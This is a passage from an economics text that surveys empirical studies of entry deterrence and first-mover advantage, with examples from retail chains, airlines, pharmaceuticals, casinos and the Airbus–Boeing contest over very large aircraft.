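Yoon notes that each chain was more likely to move first near its headquarters, in the Midwest for Kmart and the South for Walmart. The evidence for Walmart is weak because its 24% estimate has a standard error of 20 percentage points. The model also lets the region affect who moves first but not how profitable a store is. If Walmart did better in the South for some reason that the other variables don't capture, this could appear in the estimates as a first move.

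When firms can keep entering and leaving a market, there may be several equilibria even if they never move at the same moment. *Multiplicity and Uniqueness of Equilibria in Continuous-Time Dynamic Discrete Games* (Blevins and Jeong, 2026) studies two identical firms that get chances to enter or leave at random times. A computer search of 100 million versions of this game, with different profits, costs and degrees of patience, found more than one equilibrium in only 3.3% of them. The share was 16% among versions in which the market could profitably support one firm but not two, the firms were patient and their chances to move were not too rare.

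Nearly all the games with several equilibria had two stable ones that were mirror images. The two had the same combined profits and the same number of firms in the market over time, but usually a different firm was in the market in each. In the median case, the share of time a given firm spent in the market differed by 81 percentage points between the two equilibria.

Multiple equilibria were more common when entering was expensive and a firm could recover little by leaving. In the quantity game, these sunk costs protect a firm that is already in the market. Here they also make either firm's dominance easier to sustain, because each firm's decisions depend on which of them it expects to stay. Multiple equilibria are also most likely when firms can move neither very often nor very rarely. If they move very often, being in the market is hardly a commitment, and if they move very rarely, they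 have little chance to respond to each other.

### Comparing models with and without deterrence

None of the estimates so far shows that incumbents try to keep rivals out. Ciliberto and Zhang (2014), in *Multiple Equilibria and Deterrence in Airline Markets*, tested this by comparing three models of American airline markets:

- all airlines decide simultaneously whether to serve a market;
- incumbents decide before potential entrants;
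- incumbents decide first and can also pay to deter entry.

Ciliberto and Zhang count as deterrence any investment that costs the incumbent something and raises the barriers to entry. Incumbents earn more in both sequential models than in the simultaneous one, and the model with deterrence fits the data best. On average, deterrence is profitable for every airline except United. They suggest that United's investments were not credible because it was under bankruptcy protection at the time. The final version of *Multiple Equilibria And Deterrence In Airline Markets*, published in 2017, also rejects the simultaneous model in favour of the one with deterrence.

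The comparison is good evidence against treating incumbents and entrants as if they decided simultaneously. It is weaker evidence of deliberate deterrence, because it shows only that one of three models fits better than the other two. Established airlines may have other advantages, such as better gates or loyal passengers. If the models omit these, the deterrence model could fit best because it picks up their effects. Deterrence is also defined so broadly that the comparison can't identify which investments kept rivals away. United's results fit the idea that deterrence must be credible, but a bankrupt airline might behave differently for many reasons.

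### What incumbents do before a rival arrives

More direct evidence comes from incumbents that can expect a particular rival to enter. Southwest becomes much more likely to fly a route once it serves the airports at both ends. Goolsbee and Syverson's 2008 study, *How Do Incumbents Respond to the Threat of Entry?*, measures how other airlines respond between that point and Southwest's first flight on the route. The incumbents cut fares significantly, by as much as 20%, and over half of Southwest's total effect on their fares came before it started flying the route. They did not cut fares on routes from nearby competing airports that Southwest did not serve, so a general fall in costs or demand in the area is an unlikely explanation.

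Goolsbee and Syverson found mixed evidence on whether the incumbents cut fares to deter Southwest or to prepare to share the market with it. Low fares might build customer loyalty, which would be useful even if Southwest was certain to enter. One way to separate these motives is to look at routes where entry is inevitable, since any fare cuts there must have a purpose other than deterrence.

Low fares can deter Southwest only if they affect the profits it expects after entry. In *A Model of Dynamic Limit Pricing*, Gedge, Roberts and Sweeting (2014) propose that low fares do this by signaling that the incumbent's costs are low. The potential entrant can't see those costs, and they change over time, so the incumbent has to keep sending the signal, and fares stay low until entry occurs. The model has a unique equilibrium under a standard restriction on what the entrant can believe, and with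 realistic parameter values it produces fare cuts as large as the real ones. Deterrence could therefore explain the cuts, but another motive might produce cuts of the same size.

Incumbents' response also depends on who is threatening to enter. Gayle and Wu (2013) found that incumbents cut fares more when the potential entrant had a hub at one or both ends of the route, and raised fares when it was an alliance partner. This suggests that incumbents were reacting to the competition they expected, but they would do that whether they hoped to prevent entry or only to prepare for it.

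Market size can provide a sharper test of entry deterrence. In the quantity game, the leader raises its output to keep the follower out only when the fixed cost F is moderate relative to the size of the market. An incumbent trying to deter entry should therefore behave unusually in medium-sized markets, whereas most other motives would strengthen or weaken steadily with market size.

Glenn Ellison and Sara Fisher Ellison (2011) applied this test to drugs whose patents were about to expire. Incumbents in medium-sized markets advertised less and were more likely to cut their advertising just before expiry. Advertising a drug also creates demand for generic copies of it, so cutting back makes entry less attractive. The pattern is hard to explain without deterrence, although it is clearer in some of the incumbents' choices than in others.

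Capacity is closer to the commitment in Dixit's model. Anthony Cookson (2018) studied plans to open new casinos in the United States, including plans that never led to a casino. The failed plans are useful because a firm that is deterred never shows up in data on open casinos. He found that incumbents expanded when a rival planned to open nearby, and that this expansion made the rival's plan less likely to succeed.

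Incumbents may also fight after entry to discourage other entrants. In 1999 the US Department of Justice sued American Airlines over its response to three small airlines at Dallas/Fort Worth, alleging that American added flights and cut fares until the entrants left or shrank, then reduced service and raised fares again. Such conduct would fit an incumbent building a reputation for toughness, but a court dismissed the case in 2001. Ciliberto and Tamer estimate that American's presence discouraged rivals that year, but not unusually strongly for a large airline.

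### Airbus, Boeing and the largest aircraft

Krugman's aircraft game raises the question of whether a head start or a subsidy decided who entered the real industry. Boeing had a long head start in very large aircraft, because its 747 entered service in 1970 and had no rival of similar size for decades. Airbus still committed to building the larger A380 in December 2000, with European governments lending part of the development cost.

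Benjamin Esty and Pankaj Ghemawat (2002) describe the contest between Airbus and Boeing over very large aircraft as a case of failed preemption. Boeing had twice started and cancelled plans for aircraft with more than 500 seats. It could also have stretched the 747, but many buyers of the stretched version would otherwise have bought an ordinary 747. Boeing therefore had little reason to go ahead with a larger model once Airbus was committed, and announcing one did not keep Airbus out. Judd found a similar problem for an incumbent that tries to fill a market with its own products.

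Douglas Irwin and Nina Pavcnik (2004) estimated demand for wide-body aircraft and used their estimates to predict the effects of the A380. They found that the A380 could reduce the 747's share of the long-range market by up to about 15 percentage points, but would take even more sales from Airbus's own wide-body aircraft. Since Airbus also faced the problem of competing with itself, an incumbent's reluctance to do so can't fully explain why Boeing didn't build a rival to the A380. However, Boeing had more to lose in the market for the largest aircraft, where the 747 had had no competitor.

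Irwin and Pavcnik also studied a 1992 agreement between the United States and Europe to limit aircraft subsidies. Prices rose by about 3.7% afterwards, as they would expect if manufacturers' costs had risen by 5%. In Krugman's game, a subsidy matters only because it changes who produces. These estimates suggest that real subsidies also affected competition between firms already in the market.

The strongest finding that subsidies decided who entered comes from a legal dispute. In 2011 the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body accepted that without European support, Airbus would either not have existed or would have been a much weaker competitor. This is a judgement based on evidence from both sides, not a statistical estimate, and it covers several decades in which Boeing also received subsidies. It is harder to say whether the loans for the A380 alone made Airbus's commitment possible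 or only reduced its cost. Airbus ended A380 production in 2021 after building 251, too few to recover the development cost, so the market may have been too small to support even one producer.
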